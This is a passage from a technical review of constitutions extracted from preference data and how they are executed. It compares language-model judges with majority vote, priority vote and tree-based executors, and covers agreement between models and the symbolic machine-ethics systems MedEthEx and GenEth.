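In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested what judges do in such cases. To rule out misreadings of the responses, they told each judge which response had won on each of five criteria, such as correctness and concision. They instructed the judge to pick a response only if it won at least one criterion and lost none, and to report any conflict as undetermined. The instructions prohibited weighing the criteria or counting them.

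Six open-weight models, with any reasoning mode turned off, made no mistakes on pairs where the criteria didn't conflict. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, the models had been told not to decide by majority vote, but they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the positions of the two responses. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same response both times, that response had won on more criteria than the other.

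Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. But an extracted constitution gives a judge no rule for conflicts. Pan and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol real response texts and a list of criteria, without explaining how to trade the criteria off. It picked a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption that decided its choice. When given an explicit rule, it never picked a winner in a conflict. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the rule may not account for the entire difference.

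A constitution can settle some conflicts between its principles without exact weights. In HUMAINE, a dataset used by Pan and colleagues, people compared AI systems on four criteria and also named an overall winner. If every criterion must count for between 20% and 40% of the total, a system that wins three criteria and loses one wins under any permitted weights, because its three are worth at least 60%. This assumption settled 756 of the 6,693 comparisons that the strict rule had left open. The added decisions contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when the criteria didn't conflict.

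### Five executors, one list

Clifford and colleagues ran the original algorithm on preference pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. All six are small or dated by late-2026 standards. For each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model, they built a 30-principle constitution using the greedy method that maximises majority-vote accuracy on the training pairs. They held out 128 AlpacaEval pairs and 400 from each of the other datasets for testing.

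Each constitution then went to five executors. Besides the judge, majority vote and priority vote, there were two that learn from the training pairs how to combine votes. One was a single decision tree. The other, LightGBM, adds up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The table gives average results on test pairs, in percent, for the original principles and for those from ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues' refined method:

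| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| LightGBM | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

With the original principles, the judge and majority vote disagreed on 26.6% of pairs. Since there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them matched the rater on each of those pairs. Let $a$ be the share of all pairs on which only the judge was right and $b$ the share on which only majority vote was:

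$$a + b = 26.6, \qquad a - b = 64.5 - 60.7 = 3.8$$

So $a$ is 15.2 and $b$ is 11.4, and the judge was right in about 57% of the cases where it disagreed with the majority vote. Whatever it added to the written principles was right somewhat more often than not, but it also overturned many correct majority votes.

The judge's advantage is small but consistent. It did better than majority vote in 17 of the 18 combinations and tied in the other. On the training pairs, majority vote did better, at 69.5% to the judge's 66.4%, because the selection method had tuned each list to majority vote. On new pairs, majority vote dropped 8.8 points and the judge only 1.9, which suggests that the judge relied less on the particular principles it was given.

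Majority vote is weak partly because it has few votes to count. On average, a selected principle applied to about 14% of training pairs, so a list of 30 provided about four votes per pair, and often fewer. When the votes are tied, Clifford and colleagues' majority vote picks the first response. The judge can instead fall back on its own assessment of the responses, since its prompt asks for the one that is "better overall" based on the principles.

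The judge may also have had more information. Its prompt template has a slot for the user's question, while the annotator model's template has only the two samples and the principles. If the samples did not include the question, part of the judge's advantage came from having it.

Longer lists do not solve the problem for majority vote. Accuracy levelled off at around 20 to 30 principles, and on Chatbot Arena it then declined as weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

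### How ICAI+ filters and rewrites principles

The original algorithm generates all its candidate principles first and tests them afterwards. ICAI+ tests each principle on up to 100 pairs as it goes and drops poor ones early. After 20 or 50 pairs, depending on the settings, it can reject a principle that applies to fewer than 2% or 4% of them. Once a principle has at least four votes, ICAI+ can also reject it if its accuracy is below 55%.

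A principle that reaches 65% can enter the collection unchanged. If it scores between 55% and 65%, it goes back to the language model, which tries to correct the principle's errors by adding conditions or exceptions. One of the 18 combinations used thresholds of 60% and 70% instead. The process aims for 50 principles, from which the greedy method again selects 30. Finding the principles takes about 2,000 model calls and collecting votes takes 5,000, compared with 100 and 10,000 for the original.

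The rewriting adds exceptions to the principles, which leaves the executor fewer conflicts to resolve. For example, one ICAI+ principle favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". In the original format, a principle about detail and a separate one about brevity would both vote, and the executor would have to resolve the conflict.

ICAI+ principles apply far more often, to about 51% of training pairs on average, so a list of 30 principles yields about 15 votes per pair. Their accuracy also drops less on new data. The average accuracy of the original principles fell from about 72% on training pairs to 60% on test pairs, while that of the ICAI+ principles fell from 66% to 62%. Clifford and colleagues checked that rewriting contributed to the improvement by showing that majority votes over ten rewritten principles were significantly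 more accurate than votes over ten that had passed the filters unchanged.

Some principles still pass the filters by chance. A principle that applies to 20% of pairs gets only 20 votes in a test on 100 pairs. If it is unrelated to the raters' choices, it has about a 13% chance of being right on 13 or more of those votes, which is enough to reach 65% accuracy.

With the new principles, majority vote gained 3.9 points and came within 0.9 points of the judge, whose own gain of one point is within the margin of error. In Clifford and colleagues' full results, the remaining gap comes from GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model, which did 5.3 points better as a judge than with a majority vote over its own votes. For the other five models, the two methods were level on average, so using an explicit rule that people can check did not reduce their accuracy overall.

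However, majority vote may have become more like the judge partly because the model's unwritten preferences now enter through the votes. Some ICAI+ principles are so general that they come close to "select the better response". One uses the criterion "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". To vote on it, the annotator model has to decide which response is better, much as a judge would. The annotator is also prompted to choose the response that "fits better overall" when uncertain. Researchers could check this explanation by measuring how often the votes on each principle match the choices of a default judge, which sees no constitution. A principle whose votes nearly always match the default judge adds little to what the model already prefers.

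### Why a small decision tree is bad at counting

The single decision tree was the least accurate executor with both sets of principles. This may seem surprising, because a tree can represent any way of combining votes, including majority vote. Clifford and colleagues show that the tree needed for majority vote is enormous. For an odd number $d$ of principles that all vote, it has at least

$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

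leaves, a leaf being an endpoint where the tree gives its answer. For 31 principles that is $2^{15}$, or 32,768.

The proof counts leaves. The path to any leaf that outputs "first response" must include at least 16 votes for the first response. If it included only 15, the other 16 votes could all be for the second response, and the output would be wrong. At most 15 votes are therefore still free, so the leaf covers at most $2^{15}$ voting patterns. The first response wins in exactly half of all $2^{31}$ patterns, and covering those $2^{30}$ patterns takes at least $2^{30}/2^{15} = 2^{15}$ leaves. The same argument applies to leaves that output "second response", so the true minimum is at least twice the stated bound.

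With $d$ principles, priority vote needs only $2d+1$ leaves, or 63 for 31 principles. The tree checks the principles in order and stops at the first one that favours either response. Each principle adds two leaves, and one more leaf covers pairs to which no principle applies.

Clifford and colleagues had between 520 and 800 training pairs per dataset, too few to learn a tree with 32,768 leaves, which would also be too large to read. A tree small enough to learn tends towards rules in which a few principles take precedence. Their results fit this account. With ICAI+ principles, the decision tree agreed with priority vote on 95.5% of test pairs and with majority vote on 83.7%. LightGBM, which adds up many trees and can therefore approximate counting, agreed with majority vote on 89.9%.

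The theorem is about reproducing majority vote exactly on every possible pattern of votes. Real principles overlap, so many patterns never occur, and a much smaller tree might come close to majority vote on the ones that do. If raters put one consideration first, a small tree also describes them better than a count of votes.

### Models that read the same principle differently

An explicit rule removes the executor's discretion, but a language model still casts the votes. To test how much the votes depend on the choice of model, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models vote on all 60.

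With the original principles, two models agreed on whether a principle applied in 82.8% of cases. When both applied it, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper's abstract gives 73%, but its detailed table for these principles averages 72.2%. The figure for ICAI+ principles is 73.0%.

Results also vary when the same model votes twice on the same principles. The two runs favoured the same response only 80.5% of the time, even though Clifford and colleagues had set the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make output as repeatable as possible. Inconsistency within a single model could therefore account for about 20 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between models.

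Agreement was also higher among stronger models. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, nearly as often as a typical model agreed with itself. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano agreed only about 66% of the time. There is therefore little sign that the more capable models interpret the wording of a principle in systematically different ways, although they may also agree with themselves more often than a typical model does.

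*Autorubric* (2026) found a similar level of agreement between newer models. It compared verdicts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on whether the output of three AI research systems met specific criteria. The two models agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.53. Kappa was 0.65 for the clearly weakest system and 0.40 for the best, whose faults were presumably harder to spot.

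Models disagree more when a principle is vaguely worded. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot responses complied with them. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict test, since five judges who each independently erred 10% of the time would disagree in 41% of cases. But two rules drew dissent in over 85% of conversations. One of them requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to apply to routine questions, such as one about a spreadsheet.

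Courts face the same difficulty with statutes, and He and colleagues borrowed two of their remedies. One is to tell every model how to read a rule, for example narrowly by its literal text or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no such instruction. The other remedy is to rewrite a rule until a model gives more consistent verdicts when prompted to read it in 12 different ways.

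ICAI+ also rewrites rules, but it does so to match the raters' choices and doesn't reward wording that different models interpret the same way. This may explain why its rewrites raised agreement between models by less than a percentage point on which response a principle favours, and lowered it from 82.8% to 80.9% on whether a principle applies. An exception such as "unless it reduces clarity" adds another condition that models can judge differently.

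Models could agree perfectly with each other and still judge the responses differently from the rater. Pan and colleagues found this kind of difference between human raters in MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters compare the same two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also give an overall preference. They predicted each rater's overall preference with the strict rule from their experiments, which picks a response only if it wins on at least one criterion and loses on none. The rule was wrong on 16 of 2,707 choices (0.6%) when it used the rater's own scores on the three criteria, and on 780 (28.8%) when it used the average scores of the other three raters.

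The first figure may be too high, because raters who have chosen an overall favourite may adjust their other scores to match. Still, an annotator model is in the same position as the other raters. Even if a constitution contains the right considerations and combines them correctly, the model applying it could still get many choices wrong because it interprets "helpful" differently from the rater.

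### How much of the accuracy belongs to the constitution

A judge that matches 65% of raters' choices with a constitution would have matched many of them without one, so the constitution can't be credited with the full 65%. Findeis and colleagues found that on ordinary AlpacaEval labels the default judge, which has no constitution, already agreed strongly with the raters, so their constitutions had little room to improve on it. Clifford and colleagues' comparison of executors does not include a default judge, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 64.5% came from the original principles.

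In their PRISM results, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini, each with the model that wrote it as judge, reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of test choices. Yet the lists have little in common. The first ten principles from DeepSeek include expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. Those from GPT-4o-mini include giving practical advice on managing cash flow and not mentioning previous recipe failures. The principle about recipe failures probably explains few choices in conversations about values and controversial subjects. Two such different lists can reach similar accuracy if much of it comes from the judges' own preferences.

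Another way to detect this is to ask a judge for a score on each criterion as well as an overall verdict, and see how well the scores predict the verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure that does this with a regression, allowing for interactions between criteria. It cites earlier results in which the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. The paper attributes the unexplained variation to factors outside the stated criteria. But random inconsistency would also leave variation unexplained, and the repeated votes in Clifford and colleagues' experiments suggest that such inconsistency is common.

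A constitution's effect is easiest to see when the judge's own preferences oppose the choices it is meant to reproduce. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced the reversed AlpacaEval choices far better with a constitution than without one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same constitutions, did no better than chance. Findeis and colleagues tried one constitution on Claude models, which did better with it than GPT-3.5-Turbo but somewhat worse than GPT-4o. One judge's accuracy may therefore be a poor predictor of another's.

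Whether the judge's additions are useful depends on the purpose. A judge that notices the bleach helps someone who wants good labels for questions about laundry. The same judge can mislead an auditor who wants to know what raters cared about, by making an incomplete list of principles look complete. The auditor would do better with a majority vote over principles narrow enough to check, even if accuracy drops by a few points.

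Clifford and colleagues suggest using these disagreements to find pairs that the principles don't settle. If a pair's label changes when a different executor or annotator model applies the same constitution, people can examine the pair or revise the principles before anyone trains on the data. With ICAI+ principles, comparing the judge with majority vote would flag about 86 of every 400 pairs, but it would miss pairs that both label wrongly. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that on about 24% of all test pairs, the judge and majority vote gave the same label and it differed from the rater's.

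## Symbolic rules induced from cases judged by ethicists

A principle written in English gives different results when different language models interpret it. An older extraction method avoids this by learning rules made of inequalities between whole numbers, which every program applies the same way. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built two of the main systems, MedEthEx in the 2000s and GenEth about a decade later. Both learn from pairs of actions instead of pairs of chatbot responses. Ethicists interpret each pair before the program learns from it, by deciding which action is better and scoring each action on the duties at stake.

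### MedEthEx and the refused treatment

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe starting with a much simpler program, Jeremy, which added up pleasure. For each action, it multiplied each affected person's expected pleasure, from −2 to 2, by a likelihood of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and it recommended the action with the highest total. They moved on from this theory because it can permit killing one person to save five, which conflicts with most ethicists' intuitions.

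Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven duties, including keeping promises, returning favours and avoiding harm. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a particular case. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists agree, then refine it by testing it on further cases.

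MedEthEx handles a single dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both actions on three duties: avoiding harm, improving the patient's life and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores range from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The correct answers came from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

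In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, 2) on the three duties, and trying again scores (2, 2, −1). The ethicists' answer is to accept, because the decision is fully the patient's own. MedEthEx subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives (−4, −4, 3). It learned from four such cases:

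| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Difference (harm avoided, benefit, autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| A medicine that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
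| Safe surgery for a large facial growth, probably because of depression | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The learning method is inductive logic programming, which finds explicit logical rules from positive and negative examples. The four differences are the positive examples. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign, so (4, 4, −3) is a negative example. The program looks for a rule that is complete, meaning that it covers every positive example, and consistent, meaning that it covers no negative one. With $h$, $b$ and $a$ for the three differences, MedEthEx learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these clauses is true:

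- $a \ge 3$
- $h \ge -1$, $b \ge -3$ and $a \ge -1$
- $h \ge 1$ and $a \ge -2$
- $b \ge 3$ and $a \ge -2$

In words, the health worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or lose a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the decision.

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases, because harm and benefit each have three levels and the decision is either fully autonomous or not. The four clauses give exactly one answer for each case. Four examples were enough because they were well chosen. For instance, the medicine for symptoms and the facial surgery differ only in the benefit at stake, so the program can learn from them how large a benefit justifies a second attempt. Under the learned rule, the worker should accept a refusal that isn't fully autonomous in only two of the 18 cases. Four cases drawn at random would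 miss both of them 59% of the time. The article describes no test in which outside ethicists judged the 14 cases the program had not seen.

### Why not use weights?

Anderson and colleagues chose clauses partly because they believed that simple weights could not express how the duties relate. Their four cases bear this out. Suppose the duties had weights $w_h$, $w_b$ and $w_a$, and the better action always had the higher weighted total. The antibiotic and chemotherapy cases would require

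$$3w_a > 4(w_h + w_b) \quad\text{and}\quad w_h + w_b > w_a$$

Together these give $3w_a > 4w_a$, so $w_a$ must be negative, which means respect for autonomy would count against an action. But the other two cases require $w_a > w_b$ and $2w_b > w_a$, which cannot both hold if $w_a$ is negative. A weighted list of the kind that Movva and colleagues or Wojtowicz and colleagues fit to human choices would therefore get at least one of the four cases wrong.

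However, the result depends on the scale. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal scores 2 for autonomy, only one point more than accepting a doubtful one, even though full autonomy outweighs everything else. If it scored 7, the difference would rise from 3 to 8, and weights of 1.2 for harm, 0.75 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would fit all 18 cases. Clauses make up for a crude scale because they can let a score of 2 override everything else instead of counting it as twice a score of 1.

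### How GenEth raises its bounds

MedEthEx needs its duties and scales in advance. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson (2014) present in *GenEth*, builds them up during a dialogue with an ethicist. The rule it learns has the form

$$p(a_1, a_2) \leftarrow \bigvee_{j=1}^{m} \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(\Delta d_i \ge v_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $\Delta d_i$ is how much better action $a_1$ does than action $a_2$ on duty $i$, and $v_{i,j}$ is the lower bound for that duty in clause $j$. The formula is true if at least one clause has all its bounds met. Anderson and Anderson call the whole formula a principle, but it corresponds to an entire constitution, and each clause to an individual principle.

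Their main example is about driving. A driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and an automated system has to decide whether to take control. GenEth learns from one case at a time:

1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist says not to take control. The differences on (collision avoided, staying in lane, driver's autonomy) are (0, 0, 2), and the reversal is (0, 0, −2). GenEth starts with the lowest possible bounds, (−2, −2, −2), which both examples satisfy. Raising the last bound to −1 excludes the reversal, so the rule becomes "autonomy at least −1".
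2. The driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist says to take control, which gives (0, 2, −2). The reversal, (0, −2, 2), satisfies the old rule, so GenEth adds "staying in lane at least −1" to exclude it. The positive example still fails because of its autonomy score, so GenEth writes a second clause, "staying in lane at least 1".
3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and the ethicist says not to interfere. This case introduces two new duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The existing rule already gives the right answer.
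4. A bale of hay is in the road and a car is close behind, so sudden braking would cause a crash. The ethicist says to take control. The scores need a wider scale, and GenEth now needs three clauses to fit everything.

In the last two cases, the driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit for no apparent reason, and about to hit a person without having braked. The ethicist says to take control in both. From all six, GenEth learned that an action is preferable if at least one of these is true:

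- staying in lane is at least 1
- collision avoided is at least 1
- imminent harm prevented is at least 1
- keeping to the speed limit is at least 1 and imminent harm prevented is at least −1
- staying in lane, autonomy, speed limit and imminent harm prevented are all at least −1

This is a sensible summary of six cases. The fourth clause, that speeding is bad except when it prevents serious harm, is a good example of what the method can do.

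But the rule easily goes wrong outside those cases. Suppose the driver is about to hit an empty trailer, nobody is in danger, and the system can steer around it only by leaving the lane. Under the rule, taking control is preferable because it avoids a collision, and leaving the driver alone is also preferable because the car stays in its lane. The formula is true in both directions, which GenEth interprets as equal preference. The clause about collisions isn't needed to fit the six cases, because the clause about harm already covers the bale of hay. Without it, the rule would favour staying in the lane and hitting the trailer. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything a driving system would face, and their software suggests what kind of case to add next. An ethicist who thought of the trailer case could fix this problem by adding it.

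### When two verdicts conflict

GenEth can also detect when an ethicist's verdicts contradict each other. Two cases with identical scores can't have opposite verdicts, so the program prompts the ethicist for a difference between them. In an invented example, two patients refuse their medicine, and their cases have the same scores for harm and autonomy, but the ethicist wants a nurse notified about only one of them. The ethicist explains that one medicine prevents seizures and the other eases a cough, so the scale for harm needs more levels. Resolving other contradictions might require adding a duty that nobody had mentioned yet.

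Language-model extraction has no close equivalent to this conversation. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a principle's score drops when it gets a pair wrong, and no one asks the rater to explain their preference.

The procedure assumes that both verdicts are correct. When ethicists disagree, GenEth can show whether they see different duties, score the duties differently or give them different importance, but it doesn't determine who is right. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have no consensus. They expect consensus to be common in the areas where machines will work, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. This is plausible for a machine that reminds someone to take a pill, but less plausible for a chatbot that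 people ask about abortion or immigration.

### From a rule to a robot

Anderson and Anderson (2014) used GenEth in four domains: medication reminding, reconsidering a refused treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives a rule with three clauses for medication reminding. Under the first two, notifying an overseer that a patient has refused medicine is preferable if it does at least one degree better on avoiding harm or at least three degrees better on benefit. The third clause, which covers respecting the refusal, requires a difference of at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, so it does not apply when leaving the patient alone would be much more harmful.

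They also put such a rule into a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare version with six actions, including reminding a patient, notifying an overseer and charging its battery. The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree learned from an ethicist's examples uses these facts to score each action on seven duties. The robot then ranks the actions using the learned rule and carries out the top one.

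Sorting works properly only if preferences are transitive, so that an action ranked above a second, which is ranked above a third, is also above the third. Anderson and Anderson describe their principles as producing a transitive order, but clauses do not guarantee one. Suppose three invented actions score as follows on (collision avoided, staying in lane, autonomy), with zeros elsewhere:

- A: (−1, 0, −1)
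- B: (1, −1, 1)
- C: (0, 0, 1)

Under the driving rule, A ties with B and B ties with C, but C is strictly better than A, so a sorting program could put any of the three first, depending on the order in which it compares them. This could not happen in the driving system, which has only two options, but it could matter for a robot with six options.

An advantage of clauses is that people can trace them. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that GenEth can report how two options compared on each duty and which part of the rule settled the choice. Anderson and Anderson add that each clause leads back to the cases that produced it, so a system can justify a decision by pointing to similar ones. The scores are harder to explain. Liao and colleagues admit that the existing robot could not explain its actions, partly because the step from facts to scores was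 hidden in the decision tree, and they propose a formal system of arguments to make that step explicit.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson wrote 28 multiple-choice questions and gave them to five ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test because it compares a machine's answers with a human expert's. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's rules on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed on every question.

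The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with every answer. The other four agreed on 95 of 112, or 85%. GenEth had also learned from 17 of the 28 cases in the questions (four each on medication reminding and refused treatment, three on search and rescue, and six on driving). A complete and consistent rule gets these 17 right by construction, so the answers to them show only whether other ethicists share the original verdicts. The other 11 questions tested whether the rules generalise. Two of them were about driving, including one in which the driver is only mildly exceeding the speed limit.

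The refused treatment domain had the most disagreement. Anderson and Anderson suggest that machines are less likely to work there because the decisions are so sensitive, and they think rewording some questions would raise agreement. A later journal article, also titled *GenEth*, says the test "verified" the principles. That word is too strong for a test with 11 new questions and four outside ethicists.

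### A rule for two duties

A smaller example shows how little the cases determine. Suppose only two duties matter, each difference has the form (harm avoided, autonomy respected), and an ethicist has judged two cases. In the first, the better action avoids three more degrees of harm but respects autonomy one degree less, which gives (3, −1). In the second, the actions are equal on harm and the better one respects autonomy two degrees more, which gives (0, 2). The negative examples are the reversals, (−3, 1) and (0, −2).

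These two clauses fit all four examples:

- harm avoided is at least 1 and autonomy is at least −1
- harm avoided is at least 0 and autonomy is at least 1

The first covers (3, −1) and the second covers (0, 2). Neither covers a negative example, since (−3, 1) fails both bounds on harm and (0, −2) fails both bounds on autonomy.

In a new case, (3, −2), the first action avoids as much harm as before but reduces autonomy by one more degree. Neither this case nor its reversal, (−3, 2), satisfies either clause, so the rule does not favour either action. This is reasonable, because no ethicist has said whether avoiding that much harm justifies losing that much autonomy.

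A different rule also fits the data, with just one clause: harm avoided is at least −2 and autonomy is at least −1. A program that starts from the lowest bounds and raises each one only as far as necessary could well stop here. The two rules disagree about other cases:

| New case | Two clauses | One clause |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −2) | Undecided | Undecided |
| (−2, 2) | Undecided | First action preferable |
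| (1, 1) | First action preferable | Tie |

The last row is the most troubling because the first action is better on both duties, yet the one-clause rule treats the two actions as equal, since (−1, −1) also meets its bounds. Anderson and Anderson aim for the most general rule that fits, to cover as many new cases as possible, but a clause can then cover cases that nothing in the data supports. Requiring every rule to favour an action that does better on all duties would at least remove mistakes like the one in the last row.

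A model with numerical weights would decide the case (3, −2), but the two original cases don't justify either choice. Equal weights of 1 for harm and autonomy fit both original cases and give the first action a lead of 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 73% chance of being chosen. Weights of 1 for harm and 2 for autonomy also fit both cases, but lower that chance to 27%. A statistical model would give one of these probabilities, or one in between, depending on how it was fitted. The clauses leave the case undecided, so a system can refer it to a person.

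### Why disagreeing raters cannot produce a consistent rule

Everything so far depends on the verdicts not contradicting each other. Suppose the two answers about bread that did not rise are scored on practical advice and brevity, and two raters disagree about which is better. The longer answer scores one degree higher on advice and one lower on brevity, so the rater who chooses it supplies the positive example (1, −1). The rater who chooses the shorter answer supplies the positive example (−1, 1), and its reversal, (1, −1), is a negative example. The rule would have to be both true and false for (1, −1), which is impossible for any set of clauses, or any other rule, that uses only those scores.

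GenEth's remedy of looking for a missing feature doesn't help here, because both raters read the same two answers. Only a feature of the raters could explain their disagreement, such as whether they bake often or were in a hurry. The learned rule would then describe different preferences for different people, and the dataset would need to record the relevant facts about each person.

Such contradictions are almost certain in ordinary preference data. If two raters judge the same 20 pairs and have an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they never disagree is about 1%. If 70 out of 100 people choose the longer answer to the bread question, a fixed rule can match at most 70 of them, and failing to match the other 30 is not a defect in the rule.

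Careless choices cause trouble even when no two pairs have identical scores. If 50 of 1,000 pairs are labeled wrongly, a learner that must fit every label has to complicate its rule to accommodate them, often adding a clause for a single mistake. The resulting rule is long and performs badly on new pairs. Researchers can let the learner accept some errors to get a shorter rule, but the rule is then no longer guaranteed to reproduce every case. Anderson and Anderson mention the related possibility of attaching a probability to each clause, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists supported its cases.

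Researchers could also keep only the pairs on which many raters agree. This is close to what Anderson and Anderson do with ethicists, and it would make a consistent rule easier to find. However, an auditor using the rule would learn nothing about the questions that divide people. Raters can also all agree for a bad reason, such as a shared liking for long answers.

### Symbolic rules compared with extracted constitutions

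The two kinds of extraction differ at nearly every step:

| | MedEthEx and GenEth | Extracted constitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Ethicists, on cases where they agree | Raters, who often disagree |
| Who supplies the features | The ethicist, who also scores every action | Usually a language model; sometimes a sparse autoencoder or raters' justifications |
| Number of cases | Four for refused treatment, six for driving | From a few dozen pairs to many thousands |
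| Errors in the data | The ethicist has to resolve every contradiction | The method expects errors and averages over them |
| How considerations combine | Clauses with minimum scores | A language model's judgment, a vote or a set of weights |
| Unforeseen cases | An answer, a tie or no answer, depending on the scores | The executor nearly always picks a response |
| What fitting the data means | Every case is right | A high share of choices is right |

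Requiring a perfect fit protects rare concerns, because a complete rule must cover every positive case. In the earlier worked example, Inverse Constitutional AI's coverage threshold excluded the concern about a dangerous combination of medicines, but here a single verdict on that concern would require a clause that covers it. For the same reason, a mistaken verdict has as much influence as a correct one, and the method depends heavily on the people who choose the cases.

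The symbolic approach is also arguably more faithful to the ethicist's reasons. GenEth gets the relevant considerations directly from the ethicist rather than having a language model guess them, and its clauses can use only those considerations. A hidden preference for long answers can affect the rules only if it affects the ethicist's own verdicts or scores.

That exception matters because scoring also takes judgment. In the driving example, the two actions score 2 and −2 for preventing harm to people when there is a bale of hay and a car close behind. When the driver is about to run someone over, they score only 1 and −1, and both score 0 for avoiding a collision. Few people would consider hitting a pedestrian half as harmful as being hit from behind. The learned rule still gives the right answer because any advantage of at least 1 on harm is enough, but the odd scores could affect a future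 clause that weighs harm against another duty. An ethicist who already knows the answer may also adjust the scores to match it.

The biggest practical difference is that GenEth learns one rule for one kind of dilemma, with a short list of duties, while a preference dataset may contain recipes, legal questions and poems. No ethicist could score thousands of pairs on every consideration that might matter. English principles are imprecise, but a model can apply "select the response that is easier to follow" to all three kinds of text.

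### Rules with exceptions

Later researchers in machine ethics used a richer language for the rules. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, groups MedEthEx and GenEth with EthEl, an eldercare system that decides when to remind a patient about medicine, because all three learn which of two actions supersedes the other. The survey also covers answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that are consistent with them. Marek Sergot, for instance, used it for a known dilemma about people with diabetes, and wrote the rules by hand as conditional commands that other commands can override.

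Answer set programming is useful in ethics because it handles defaults and exceptions directly. An invented rule for a company's support staff might be

$$\text{unethical}(r) \leftarrow \text{reveals address}(r),\ \text{not}\ \text{verified}(r)$$

A reply that reveals a customer's address is unethical unless the system can establish that the person asking has proved their identity. The rule expresses this condition with "not", which means "there is no proof that". If proof arrives later, the solver withdraws the conclusion that the reply is unethical, without anyone editing the rule.

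*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) combines such rules with learning. Companies' codes of ethics for dealing with customers use abstract words like "confidentiality" and "honesty", which mean different things in different situations. Programmers first write rules for the parts of a code that give a clear procedure. Inductive logic programming then learns the missing detailed rules from interactions with customers over time. In the example above, the code might only require confidentiality. The learner could infer from acceptable replies to verified customers and unacceptable replies to strangers that whether a reply is acceptable depends on the person's identity.

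This reverses the direction of Inverse Constitutional AI. The company first supplies the general principles, and the cases then show what they mean in practice. This makes sense for anyone who already has a constitution, since most disputes about a principle such as "be honest" are about how to apply it. The learner still needs the relevant facts in logical form. For example, it can't discover that proof of identity matters unless someone has recorded whether each customer provided it.

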